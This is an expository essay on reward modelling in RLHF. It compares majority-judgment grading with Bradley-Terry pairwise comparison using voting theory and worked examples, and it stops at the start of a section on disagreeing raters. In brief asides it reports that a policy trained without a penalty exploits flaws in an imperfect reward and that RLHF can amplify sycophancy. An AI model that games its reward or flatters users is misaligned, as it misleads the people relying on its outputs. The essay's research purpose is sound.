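# Majority judgment or forced pairwise comparison: turning partial human evaluations of AI outputs into a learned reward

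## How human judgments become a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good result, such as whether a condolence letter is kind. Its early successes were in control problems and text summarisation (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one of several stages in training a language model, alongside practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

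Nearly everyone who uses the method asks people to compare two answers and pick the better one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert calls this "a convention, not a law". An alternative from voting theory is to have people grade answers in words, then to rank the answers by their median grade. To see what this would change, we first need to know how a judgment is used once it has been collected.

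### From outputs to a trained policy

The model being trained is called the policy. It has usually already learned to respond to requests by training on example answers. For a given prompt, the developer samples several answers (outputs) from the policy and shows them to people (raters). The developer then uses the raters' judgments to train a second model, the reward model. This is typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y. A better output should get a higher number.

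Training a policy takes far more outputs than people could read, so the reward model scores them in place of human raters. The developer can use those scores to select among finished outputs or to train the policy to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Either way, errors in the scores affect the outputs users see.

### Two kinds of judgment and two losses

A pairwise comparison is a rater's statement of which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. To get numbers out of such statements, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It ties the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B to the difference in their rewards:

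P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If outputs A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and at two points it is 88%. Training minimises the log loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), summed over the comparisons. When the reward model scores A two points higher, a rater who picks A adds 0.13 to the loss and a rater who picks B adds 2.13, so the second rater's choice narrows the gap between the scores much more than the first rater's choice widens it.

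Only the difference r(A) − r(B) enters the formula, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that comparisons can identify only reward differences, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the free constant may vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first output is better than the second. One of the selection schemes that Lambert describes nevertheless pools the outputs for all prompts and keeps the highest-scored ones for further training, which relies on comparisons across prompts that no rater made.

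Each rater only says "A" or "B", which doesn't directly show how large the gap between two scores should be. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the Bradley-Terry formula. Every output has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to each output's value and picks the output with the higher total, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the randomness comes from disagreement between raters, and the gap measures how unevenly their choices are split. If 60% of raters pick A, the gap is about 0.4; if 90% do, it is about 2.2.

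Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while comparisons with this particular kind of noise also reveal the spacing between them. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If real raters err or disagree in some other pattern, the fitted model still produces gaps between scores, but those gaps no longer have the meaning the formula gives them.

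A grade is a rater's verdict on one output, chosen from an ordered scale of words. The developer codes the words as numbers, say Poor = 0, Fair = 1, Good = 2 and Excellent = 3, and trains the reward model to predict the coded grade g by minimising the squared error, (r(x, y) − g)². Unlike comparisons, grades set the level of each score as well as the differences between scores, so the best of five bad outputs can still get a low score.

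This procedure involves two implicit choices. The coding treats the step from Poor to Fair as equal to the step from Good to Excellent, although the raters never said the steps were equal. Fitting by squared error also averages the grades when several raters grade the same output, because the mean minimises the total squared error. For example, grades of Fair, Good, Excellent and Excellent pull the reward towards 2.25.

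Both losses produce usable reward models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters grade outputs on a five-point scale and also compare them in pairs, then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, the model trained by regression on the helpfulness grades scored 93.0. The plain Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5, and a version that gives more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. A model trained first on the grades and then on the comparisons with the weighted loss scored 93.7.

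That result is nearly a tie, which is unsurprising mathematically. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small squared error on individual scores also limits the error in the predicted pairwise preferences. But RewardBench only counts whether the better answer got the higher score, and does not measure whether the gap between the scores is the right size.

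### Few judgments, several raters

A language model can produce a practically endless number of different outputs for a single prompt, and human judgments cost money. Lambert puts the price of serious data collection at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. So the data are always a partial evaluation, in which each rater has judged only some of the outputs and most outputs have few judgments or none.

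Sun and colleagues illustrate how few comparisons reward modelling has per output by contrasting it with a public leaderboard where people compare whole AI models. There, 130 models had gone through more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an output typically appears in exactly one comparison, so N outputs come with N/2 comparisons. That is far too few to estimate a separate score for each output, because doing so from random pairings takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

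A reward model can learn from partial human judgments because it scores each output from features of its text rather than estimating each output separately. A judgment on one output therefore also shifts the scores of outputs that resemble it. However, *ResponseRank* (2025) carries over a classical condition on Bradley-Terry estimates: scores are comparable only between outputs, or features of outputs, that the training comparisons connect, and are otherwise guesses.

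Some outputs do get several raters, and the raters disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes each rater as having an unobserved reward function of their own, which the usual training procedure merges with everyone else's into a single scalar. How to merge them is a voting problem, with outputs as the candidates. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show how much can hang on the answer. In their example 23 voters rank three options:

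| Number of voters | Their ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules pick three different winners from the same 23 people's rankings. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes, after which A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). It drops the narrowest majority, A's win over B, so B wins.

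Every reward model has such a rule. If each of these voters compared every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit would give the Borda order, because with equally many comparisons per pair it ranks options by their total number of wins. Wang and colleagues handled disagreement more directly. Three to five raters judged most pairs on a scale from −3 to 3, and the team averaged the three most similar verdicts and rounded the result. They discarded the 10% of pairs where even those three verdicts spanned more than two points, and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. A pair with verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, was dropped. This is a reasonable way to remove careless work, but it is also a voting rule that ignores a lone dissenter.

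Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that no method of turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking can meet three conditions at once: it always respects unanimous preferences, it decides between A and B only by how people rank A against B, and it doesn't make one person a dictator. The theorem concerns rankings, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that voting theorists have since studied other kinds of input, including the grades that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed.

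### Errors of order and errors of spacing

A reward learned from partial judgments is distorted if its order or spacing of outputs differs from what complete judgments by all raters would give under the same rule. The rule is held fixed so that distortion refers only to the effect of missing judgments. If the mean and the median of a full set of grades disagree about which output is better, neither is distorted. They are different rules, and the choice between them is a matter of values.

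Suppose five raters would grade an output Excellent, Good, Good, Fair and Poor, and the rule is to take the mean. On the coding above, the output's correct score is 1.6. If only the last two raters see it, it scores 0.5 instead. It then ranks below an output correctly scored at 1.2, which is an error of order. It still ranks above an output correctly scored at 0.3, but its lead shrinks from 1.3 to 0.2, which is an error of spacing.

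How much an error in the spacing between scores matters depends on how the developer uses them. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from the policy and returns the one with the highest score. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) notes that only the order of the scores matters here, because any transformation that preserves the order leaves the selection unchanged.

Policy training usually maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as a safeguard, since a policy trained without it tends to exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward. The optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the output's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Because of the exponential, the differences between rewards determine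 how probability is redistributed among the outputs.

Take a policy that gives outputs A, B and C a third of the time each, and set τ to 1. Two reward models agree that A is best and C worst, but differ about B:

| Rewards of A, B, C | Shares of A, B, C under best-of-3 | Shares of A, B, C after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 70%, 26%, 4% | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 70%, 26%, 4% | 49%, 44%, 7% |

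In the penalised training that developers normally use, the policy depends on the spacing of the rewards as well as their order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to preserve the order. That is right for selection and for a policy trained without a penalty, which would give A every time. With a penalty, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, and a developer can offset a change of overall scale by adjusting τ, but any other change of spacing produces a different policy. Experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also suggest that spacing matters. A reward model that ordered every pair correctly but gave the outputs nearly equal scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models with better-separated scores.

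*BOND* (2024) proves that best-of-n selection has the same result as penalised training where the reward is the logarithm of an output's quantile rank among the policy's own outputs. A developer who distrusts the spacing between scores can therefore train on ranks instead. Using ranks does not correct outputs that are scored in the wrong order, and these errors do the most damage at the top of the scale. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that best-of-n selection and penalised training both amplify any bad behaviour that is over-represented among the highest-scored outputs.

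### The question and three answers to it

People disagree about whether graded evaluation could replace forced comparison as the source of a reward when each rater has judged only some of the outputs. Supporters of majority judgment want raters to grade as many outputs as they can in plain words, and they use the median grade so that a few extreme graders cannot sway the result. Supporters of pairwise comparison argue that people find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to say how good either is, although a forced choice doesn't let them answer "equal" or "both bad". A third group wants to keep the information about degree that both methods partly discard, either by averaging grades or by asking raters how much better one output is than the other.

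No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on majority-judgment grades, so the evidence has to come from theory, elections, and studies that each test one part of the problem.

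## The case for majority judgment

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki designed majority judgment for elections and juries. They think ordinary ballots measure support badly. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) gives the example of the 2002 French presidential election. Jacques Chirac won 19.9% of the vote in the first round and 82.2% in the second, because left-wing voters backed him to stop the extreme-right candidate, Jean-Marie Le Pen. These voters also thought poorly of Chirac, but they couldn't show that on the ballot.

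A rater forced to choose between two AI outputs cannot say that both are bad. A full ranking doesn't show this either, since the top output may be excellent or only the least bad of a poor set. Balinski and Laraki therefore ask for a separate grade for each option.

### Grades as a shared language

The proposal depends on raters meaning roughly the same thing by the same word. Balinski and Laraki argue that two people who grade an option Excellent agree about more than two people who each rank it first. They don't think grading is objective, and they note that at a 1976 wine tasting, eleven connoisseurs gave the same wine marks from 2 to 17 out of 20. But schools, wine juries and diving judges have long used graded scales, and the grades have acquired their meaning through use. To keep voters' understanding of the grades similar, a ballot should have a precise question and five to seven grades.

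Balinski and Laraki also distinguish merit from satisfaction. A left-wing voter in 2002 was delighted to see Chirac beat Le Pen and would have been miserable to see him beat the socialist Lionel Jospin. The same voter could have given Chirac the same grade, Fair or Poor, in both cases, because the grade concerns Chirac's merit rather than the voter's satisfaction with the outcome.

### The Orsay experiment

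*Election by Majority Judgment* (Balinski and Laraki, 2011) reports a test that asked ordinary voters to grade a dozen options this way during the French presidential election of 2007. The researchers chose three of the twelve voting precincts in Orsay, a town near Paris. On the day of the first round, they invited people who had just cast their official vote to fill in a second ballot. It asked them to judge "in conscience" what kind of president each of the twelve candidates would be, using the grades Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and To Reject. A blank counted as To Reject, which would be a harsh rule for AI outputs that a rater never saw.

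Of the 2,360 people who voted officially, 1,752 took part (74%), and 1,733 of their ballots were valid. Most voters needed about a minute. The average ballot distributed its twelve grades like this:

| Excellent | Very Good | Good | Acceptable | Poor | To Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.74 | 2.27 | 4.55 |

Only 52% of voters gave any candidate an Excellent, and a third gave their highest grade to two or more candidates. Just 14% used all six grades. A single-vote ballot would not show that roughly half the voters thought no candidate was excellent, or that many had no single favourite.

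In another town, researchers asked voters to rank the same twelve candidates. About 60% took part, and only 41% of the valid ballots ranked all twelve. Balinski and Laraki conclude that ranking many candidates is hard. They are probably right, but we can infer little from this about how hard it is to compare two outputs at a time.

The evidence for a shared language is indirect. Voters used each grade about as often in one precinct as in another, averaging, for instance, 0.7 Excellents per ballot in all three precincts and between 4.3 and 4.7 To Rejects. Preferences inferred from the grades put the socialist Ségolène Royal ahead of the conservative Nicolas Sarkozy by 52.3% to 47.7%. She won 51.3% in the same precincts in the second round two weeks later, so the grades clearly carried real information. However, similar averages don't show that individuals used the words alike, because severe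 and lenient graders can cancel out among several hundred voters, but not among three people rating an AI output.

A later use of majority judgment was more like AI rating because each voter graded only some of the candidates. In 2016 the organisers of LaPrimaire.org, an online primary for independent candidates, randomly assigned each voter five of the twelve candidates to grade, so that every candidate received about the same number of grades.

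### From grades to a ranking

An option's majority grade is the median of its grades, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of grades is even. It is called the majority grade because a majority thinks the option deserves at least that grade and a majority thinks it deserves at most that grade. In Orsay, 53.4% of voters graded the Green candidate Dominique Voynet Acceptable or better and 70.3% graded her Acceptable or worse, so her majority grade was Acceptable.

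To rank two options with equally many grades:

1. Sort each option's grades from best to worst and find its majority grade.
2. If the majority grades differ, the option with the higher one ranks first.
3. If they are the same, remove one grade equal to the majority grade from each list and find the new majority grades.
4. Repeat until they differ. If the lists run out first, the options had identical grades and are tied.

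Suppose five raters grade two outputs, A and B:

| Stage | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All grades | Excellent, Good, Good, Good, Poor | Excellent, Excellent, Good, Poor, Poor |
| Majority grade | Good | Good |
| After removing one Good | Excellent, Good, Good, Poor | Excellent, Excellent, Poor, Poor |
| New majority grade | Good | Poor |

A wins. Balinski and Laraki object to calling this a median with a tie-break added. They describe the method as one comparison of the middle grades. It removes equal numbers of the highest and lowest grades from both options, leaving the smallest middle blocks that differ, which here are Good, Good, Good for A and Excellent, Good, Poor for B. If one block is at least as good at every position, its option wins. Otherwise, as here, the option whose raters agree more wins. This rule reflects a value judgment that an output most raters find good is better than one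 that splits them between excellent and poor.

A shorter method works when there are many raters. It uses p, the share of an option's grades above its majority grade, and q, the share below it. The option gets a plus if p is larger than q, and a minus otherwise. If two options have the same majority grade, a plus beats a minus. Between two pluses, the option with the larger p wins, and between two minuses, the one with the smaller q wins. In the example, p and q are both 20% for A and both 40% for B, so both outputs are Good−, and A wins because its q is smaller.

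The leading candidates in Orsay all had the majority grade Good:

| Candidate | Above Good | Majority grade | Below Good | Official vote in the three precincts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Bayrou | 44.3% | Good+ | 30.6% | 25.5% |
| Ségolène Royal | 39.4% | Good− | 41.5% | 29.9% |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 38.9% | Good− | 46.9% | 29.0% |

Bayrou, a centrist, came third in the official vote but first by majority judgment. Le Pen came fourth in the official vote but last by majority judgment, because 74.4% of voters graded him "To Reject".

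Majority judgment doesn't add grades together, so a developer who uses it to rank outputs doesn't have to decide how many points a grade of Good is worth.

### Adding or removing options

An output's majority grade depends only on the grades that raters gave it, including at every step of the tie-break. Adding or dropping a third output therefore cannot change the order of outputs A and B if raters' grades for A and B stay the same.

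Rules based on rankings lack this property. In the earlier example with 23 voters, C won the Borda count, but without A, B beats C by 13 votes to 10. Balinski and Laraki give a case from the 1997 European figure skating championships, where the judges' marks served only to produce rankings. The French skater Philippe Candeloro stood third after his performance, then moved up to second after a later skater, who finished sixth, had performed.

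This matters for reward data because the set of outputs sampled for a prompt depends on chance. But Balinski and Laraki admit that the guarantee depends on absolute grades. If people change their grades when options enter or leave, the order of the remaining options can change too. A rater may well give a mediocre answer a lower grade when it appears beside a brilliant one.

### What a rater can gain by misreporting

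If five raters grade an output Excellent, Good, Fair, Fair and Poor, its majority grade is Fair. The second rater thinks the output deserves Good and wants that to be the majority grade. Reporting Excellent would change nothing, because this rater's grade is already above the median, and reporting a lower grade could only leave the median unchanged or lower it. Similarly, a rater below the median can't lower it by reporting a lower grade, and reporting a higher one could only leave it unchanged or raise it. A rater at the median already has the result they want.

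So no rater can bring an output's majority grade closer to their own view by misreporting. Balinski and Laraki call this strategy-proofness in grading and derive it from a theorem that Hervé Moulin published in 1980. It also holds for a group of raters who all want a higher grade or all want a lower one. But under averaging, the second rater could have pulled the result towards Good by reporting Excellent.

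The protection doesn't extend to rankings. In the earlier example with outputs A and B, a rater who honestly considers A Good and B Excellent might report Poor for A to help B win. A's grades are then Excellent, Good, Good, Poor, Poor. Its majority grade is still Good, consistent with the theorem. But when one Good is removed from each output, both have a majority grade of Poor. When one Poor is then removed from each, A's majority grade is Good and B's is Excellent, so B wins. A rater who cares about the order can gain by changing how many grades lie above or below the median, even when the median stays the same.

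The economist Jean-François Laslier thinks advocates of the method blur this distinction. In *The strange "Majority Judgment"* (2018), he observes that when two candidates share a median, everyone who prefers the first wants to grade it above the median and the second below. Averaging creates the same incentive to exaggerate.

Balinski and Laraki agree that no protection is complete. They prove that every grading rule meeting their basic conditions, such as equal treatment of voters and of candidates, a consistent ranking, and independence from other options, sometimes lets voters gain by misreporting their grades when the rule is used to rank candidates. If a rule never did, then for any two candidates, each voter could give the one they prefer the top grade and the other the bottom grade without changing the result. The rule would then only count how many voters prefer each candidate to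 the other, and majorities counted this way can form a cycle, which violates the consistent ranking condition.

Majority judgment has a proven but partial guarantee. If the scale has enough grades to express every preference, a rater who prefers B to A may be able to raise B's standing or lower A's, but never both. The rater in the example could lower A's standing but not raise B's.

In *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, his reply to Laslier, Balinski (2018) uses 737 ballots from a 2012 French presidential poll to estimate the practical effect of exaggerated grades. François Hollande's majority grade was Good and Sarkozy's was Fair. Of the voters who preferred Sarkozy, 76% had already graded him above Fair and Hollande below Good, so they gained nothing by exaggerating. Balinski then supposed that 86% of Sarkozy's supporters gave Sarkozy the top grade and Hollande the bottom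 one, and found that Hollande still led under majority judgment. When the grades were coded from 0 to 6 and averaged, the same exaggeration turned Hollande's lead of 3.00 to 2.48 into a defeat by 2.56 to 2.94.

That is a large difference in resistance, but the test favoured majority judgment because the two candidates had different majority grades, and Laslier's objection concerns candidates who share one. Balinski and Laraki also resampled ballots from several experiments and polls, and report that majority judgment resisted manipulation better than averaging, approval voting and the Borda count. Only pairwise majority rule did as well.

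Voters in Orsay may have been honest only because nothing depended on their ballots. Balinski and Laraki answer this objection with a decision that had real stakes. In 2015, sixteen members of a university council in Paris graded three candidates for a doctoral fellowship A, B or C. Twelve of the 48 grades were Bs, and eleven of the sixteen members gave at least one B. The sample is small, but not everyone in it exaggerated.

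### Disagreement with pairwise majorities

Critics most often complain that majority judgment can reject the option that most people prefer. Take outputs X and Y, with the same five raters grading both:

| Output | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Majority grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Excellent | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Y | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | Good |

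Raters 1, 2 and 3 prefer X, so X wins a pairwise vote by three to two. Y has the higher majority grade.

Balinski and Laraki reply that pairwise majorities are unreliable. Suppose three raters grade one output Fair, Good and Excellent, and a second output Good, Excellent and Poor, in the same order of raters. Two of the three prefer the second output. But the first output's grades dominate the second's, meaning that when both sets are sorted from best to worst, the first is at least as good at every place and better at one or more. Here both outputs have an Excellent and a Good, and the first output's last grade is Fair while the second's is Poor. Balinski and Laraki call it the domination paradox when a majority vote picks the dominated option, and they show that it could happen on a large scale. Hollande's grades in the 2012 poll dominated Sarkozy's, but voters could have produced the same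 totals for each grade while preferring Sarkozy by 60% to 26%.

This is a good argument against treating majority preference as infallible. It doesn't settle the case of X and Y, where neither output dominates because X has the only Excellent grade.

In their second reply, they identify when the two methods agree. A pair of options is polarised if no rater grades both options higher than another rater does. X and Y are not polarised, because rater 1 grades both higher than rater 2 does. The same grades can be rearranged to make the pair polarised, with X getting Excellent, Fair, Fair, Fair, Poor and Y getting Poor, Poor, Good, Good, Good, in rater order. Y now wins the pairwise vote by three to two, in agreement with majority judgment. Balinski and Laraki prove that, among rules that meet their conditions, only majority judgment always agrees with majority rule on polarised pairs, provided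 there are many voters, no ties and enough grades.

They also appeal to strength of feeling. The political scientist Robert Dahl asked in 1956 whether a voting rule could stop an apathetic majority from overriding a passionate minority. Majority judgment sometimes does this, but not reliably. In the X and Y example, three raters prefer X by one grade each, and two prefer Y, one by one grade and the other by two, so the preferences on each side total three grades.

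Laslier gives a much more extreme example of the problem. Among 101 voters marking out of 20, fifty give A 20 and B 11, another fifty give A 9 and B 0, and one gives A 9 and B 10. All but the last voter prefer A by nine marks, but B wins because its median is 10 and A's is 9. Balinski dismisses the example as wildly improbable because it has a single voter between two widely separated blocs.

He is probably right about elections. But wide gaps around the middle grade must be much more common with only five raters per output, so the reply is weaker for reward data. The better defence of Y over X is that three of the five raters think Y is good and only one thinks X is. This is acceptable to someone who wants a reward to express quality, but not to someone who wants it to express which output people would choose.

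The choice between grading rules may matter less often than these examples suggest. In Orsay, one candidate's grades dominated the other's in 50 of the 66 pairs. When a jury of six graded six doctoral students in Paris in 2015, one student's grades dominated the other's in 13 of the 15 pairs. Any rule that respects domination, including an average, orders those pairs the same way.

### The no-show paradox

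Under majority judgment, a voter who prefers A can sometimes help A by not voting. In an example that Laslier adapts, nine friends grade two restaurants and majority judgment picks A. Two latecomers then grade A Excellent and B Very Good, and majority judgment picks B instead. Their high grades move the median one place up each restaurant's list of grades. A's next grade up is also Quite Good, so its median doesn't change, but B's median rises from Acceptable to Good.

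Balinski answers that the jump requires a gap in B's grades exactly at the median, and that no experiment with a hundred or more voters has produced such a gap. He adds that the latecomers saw little difference between the restaurants. If they had graded A Good or better and B Acceptable or worse, A would have won. Rules that always elect a candidate who wins every pairwise vote can also suffer from the paradox. Balinski and Laraki say that, among grading rules, only those that add up points avoid it.

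The reply about gaps depends on having many voters, and reward data often have three to five raters. Here is the paradox at that size:

| Output | First three raters | Majority grade | Two more raters | Majority grade of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fair, Fair, Fair | Fair | Excellent, Excellent | Fair |
| B | Good, Poor, Poor | Poor | Good, Good | Good |

Both new raters prefer A, but adding their grades puts B ahead. The grades are not unusual, and a developer who buys extra ratings for a close case could easily get this result.

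Laslier also points out that raters who see no difference between the options can change the result. If the two latecomers grade both restaurants Excellent, the group goes to B, and if they grade both Acceptable, it goes to A. Balinski thinks this is right, because a person who finds both options excellent holds a different opinion from one who finds both inadequate. His defence works if the grades reflect real differences of opinion. But if one rater is simply more generous than another, the choice of rater can decide which output wins.

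### The neglected half

Laslier's deeper criticism is that choosing the highest median means finding the half of the population that is easiest to satisfy, picking the option whose lowest grade within that half is highest, and ignoring the other half.

He illustrates this with voters spread along a line from left (0) to right (1), who grade candidates by how close they are. If 51% of voters are in the right half, the middle voter is at about 0.51, and a candidate there would win every pairwise vote. But a candidate at about 0.75 gets the best median grade, because the voters to the right of 0.51 are the most tightly packed half of the population and all of them are within a quarter of the line from 0.75. A tiny shift in opinion has therefore moved the winner from the centre of the whole population to the centre of one side.

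Balinski replies that the median depends on every voter's grade. One could equally describe it as the highest grade left after discarding the upper half, and any voter who joins, leaves or changes their grade can change it. He also thinks the left-right line is far too simple a model of politics, and welcomes a rule that lets candidates away from the exact centre compete.

Every rater counts towards the median, but when two outputs have different medians, it makes no difference how far below the median the unhappy raters are. Suppose output C gets Good, Good, Good, Poor, Poor and output D gets Excellent, Excellent, Fair, Fair, Fair. C wins by Good to Fair, although two raters found it Poor and nobody found D worse than Fair. Ignoring the severity of the two Poors is useful if they came from careless raters, but it is a serious fault if they came from the only two raters who noticed that the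 answer was insulting. A developer can't tell which is true from the grades alone.

### Sensitivity of the tie-break

With only five to seven grades, many outputs will share a majority grade, so the tie-break decides much of the ranking. In its short form, a small change in the grades can move an output a long way. Suppose output E has 40% of its grades above Good and 39% below, and output F has 30% above and 20% below. Both are Good+, and E ranks first because 40% is more than 30%. If one rater in a hundred changes E's grade from just above Good to just below it, E has 39% above and 40% below, becomes Good−, and drops behind F and every other Good+ output.

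Fabre (2020), in *Tie-breaking the Highest Median*, keeps the median and proposes three other ways to separate options that share one. He calls them typical, usual and central judgment. Applied to E and F, they give these scores:

| Rule | How it scores an option | E before | E after | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judgment | Share above the median minus share below | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Usual judgment | That difference divided by the share at the median | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
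| Central judgment | Share above relative to share below | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.50 |

All three put F ahead both times, and E's score barely changes. According to Electowiki's *Majority Judgment*, Fabre argues that all three are less sensitive to noise than the original, and that usual judgment is the most robust but requires a more complex calculation.

Balinski and Laraki had already considered ranking by the difference between the two shares, but they rejected it because only their own tie-break always agrees with majority rule on polarised pairs. In the 2012 poll, Philippe Poutou of the extreme left and Marine Le Pen of the extreme right both had the majority grade Poor. Poutou had 26.2% of his grades above Poor and 45.7% below, while Le Pen had 46.1% above and 47.6% below. Majority judgment ranks Poutou higher because slightly fewer voters graded him below Poor, whereas typical judgment ranks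 Le Pen higher because far more voters graded her above Poor. If a fully polarised electorate had given these same grades, Poutou would have won the pairwise vote by 47.6% to 46.1%.

For noisy ratings of AI outputs, the stability of Fabre's formulas seems worth more than agreement with majority rule in a special case. However, a weakness of his formulas is that they can leave outputs tied when the panel is small. In the five-rater example, A and B each have equal shares of grades above and below Good, so all three formulas leave them tied. Majority judgment separates any two outputs whose grades are not identical.

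## The case for pairwise comparison

Unlike majority judgment, pairwise comparison doesn't need raters to share a scale of verbal grades. This is the best reason to use it, especially when only a few people judge each output.

### One rater sees both outputs

Suppose a lenient rater would grade output A Excellent and output B Good, while a strict rater would grade A Fair and B Poor. If the strict rater grades only A and the lenient rater grades only B, B gets the higher grade even though both raters think A is better. Either rater would choose A if asked to compare the two outputs.

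*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) models a rater as picking whichever output has the higher value for that rater. Only the order of the two values matters, so a rater who marks everything down by the same amount still makes the same choices. This remains true if raters choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry model, because the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the values. Comparisons therefore need no correction for severity. A developer who collects grades could try to estimate each rater's severity and correct for it, but that takes many grades per rater.

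*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) also favors comparison because it is supposed to be easier, a claim that only measurements of people's reliability can settle. The argument about severity holds whether or not comparing is easier, but a forced choice records neither ties nor how much better one output is than the other.

### Predicting comparisons that nobody made

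Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that A beats B equal exp(gap), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. If A beats B in three of four comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, so the fitted gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If B beats C in two of three, the odds are 2 to 1 and the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Nobody has compared A with C. But each output has a single reward, so the gaps add up:

ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 6 ≈ 1.79

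The model therefore predicts that A beats C with odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. The two sets of comparisons can come from different people. Twenty outputs form 190 pairs, but a chain of 19 pairs is enough to link them all.

The prediction assumes that one number per output explains everyone's choices. Suppose raters later compare A with C seven times, and A wins only four. No three rewards can reproduce all three win rates, so the fit has to compromise:

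| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted before A met C | Fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 75% | 63% |
| B over C | 67% | 67% | 51% |
| A over C | 57% | 86% | 64% |

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit always compromises by picking the rewards whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probabilities. It weights each pair by how often raters compared it. The A-C result has so much influence here because it rests on seven comparisons, as many as the other two pairs combined.

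They also identify a case in which the formula is exact. If the winning output for each prompt comes from one source and the losing output comes independently from another, the reward is the logarithm of how many times likelier the winning source is to produce the output than the losing source. A developer can meet this condition by pairing outputs from a good generator with outputs from a bad one. The condition isn't guaranteed to hold when people choose between two samples from the same policy.

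### When no finite reward fits

If A had won all four comparisons with B, the loss would keep falling as the gap between their rewards grew, so no finite gap would minimize it. L. R. Ford published the general condition for a finite solution in 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains it using a graph with an arrow from each output to every output it has beaten at least once. A unique set of finite rewards exists, apart from the free constant, exactly when it is possible to get from any output to any other by following the arrows.

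The example with A, B and C meets this condition because B beat A once and C beat B once. The condition fails if an output has never lost, or if a group of outputs has never lost to an output outside the group. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that comparing enough pairs to connect all the outputs doesn't guarantee the condition, and that a developer can check it only after seeing which outputs won. When the condition fails, some fitted win probabilities can reach 0 or 1, as Butler observes in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

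In reward modelling, it nearly always fails if every output has its own free score, because an output typically appears in only one comparison, so every winner has no losses.

One remedy is regularisation, which penalises large rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues add λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss, which guarantees a single finite solution. If A has won four out of four and the penalty is added to the summed loss, the gap is about 3.2 when λ is 0.1 and about 1.5 when λ is 1. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) instead alters the win counts slightly. For instance, giving each side an extra half win makes the score 4.5 to 0.5 and the gap ln 9, or about 2.2. With either method, the raters have determined that A is better, but the size of the gap depends on the developer's settings. That size affects penalised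 policy training but not best-of-n selection.

Reward models already include the other remedy, because they score outputs from shared features. Suppose a polite output beats a rude one in one comparison, and a different polite output loses to a rude one in another. Neither winner has lost a comparison, but the two results push the weight on politeness in opposite directions, which keeps it finite. Reward models still need regularisation, because a model flexible enough to get every training comparison right can keep reducing its loss by widening the gaps between scores.

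### Raters who disagree

So far, we have treated disagreement between raters only as noise around a common reward. But raters often want different things, and the main theoretical objections to pairwise comparison concern this case.

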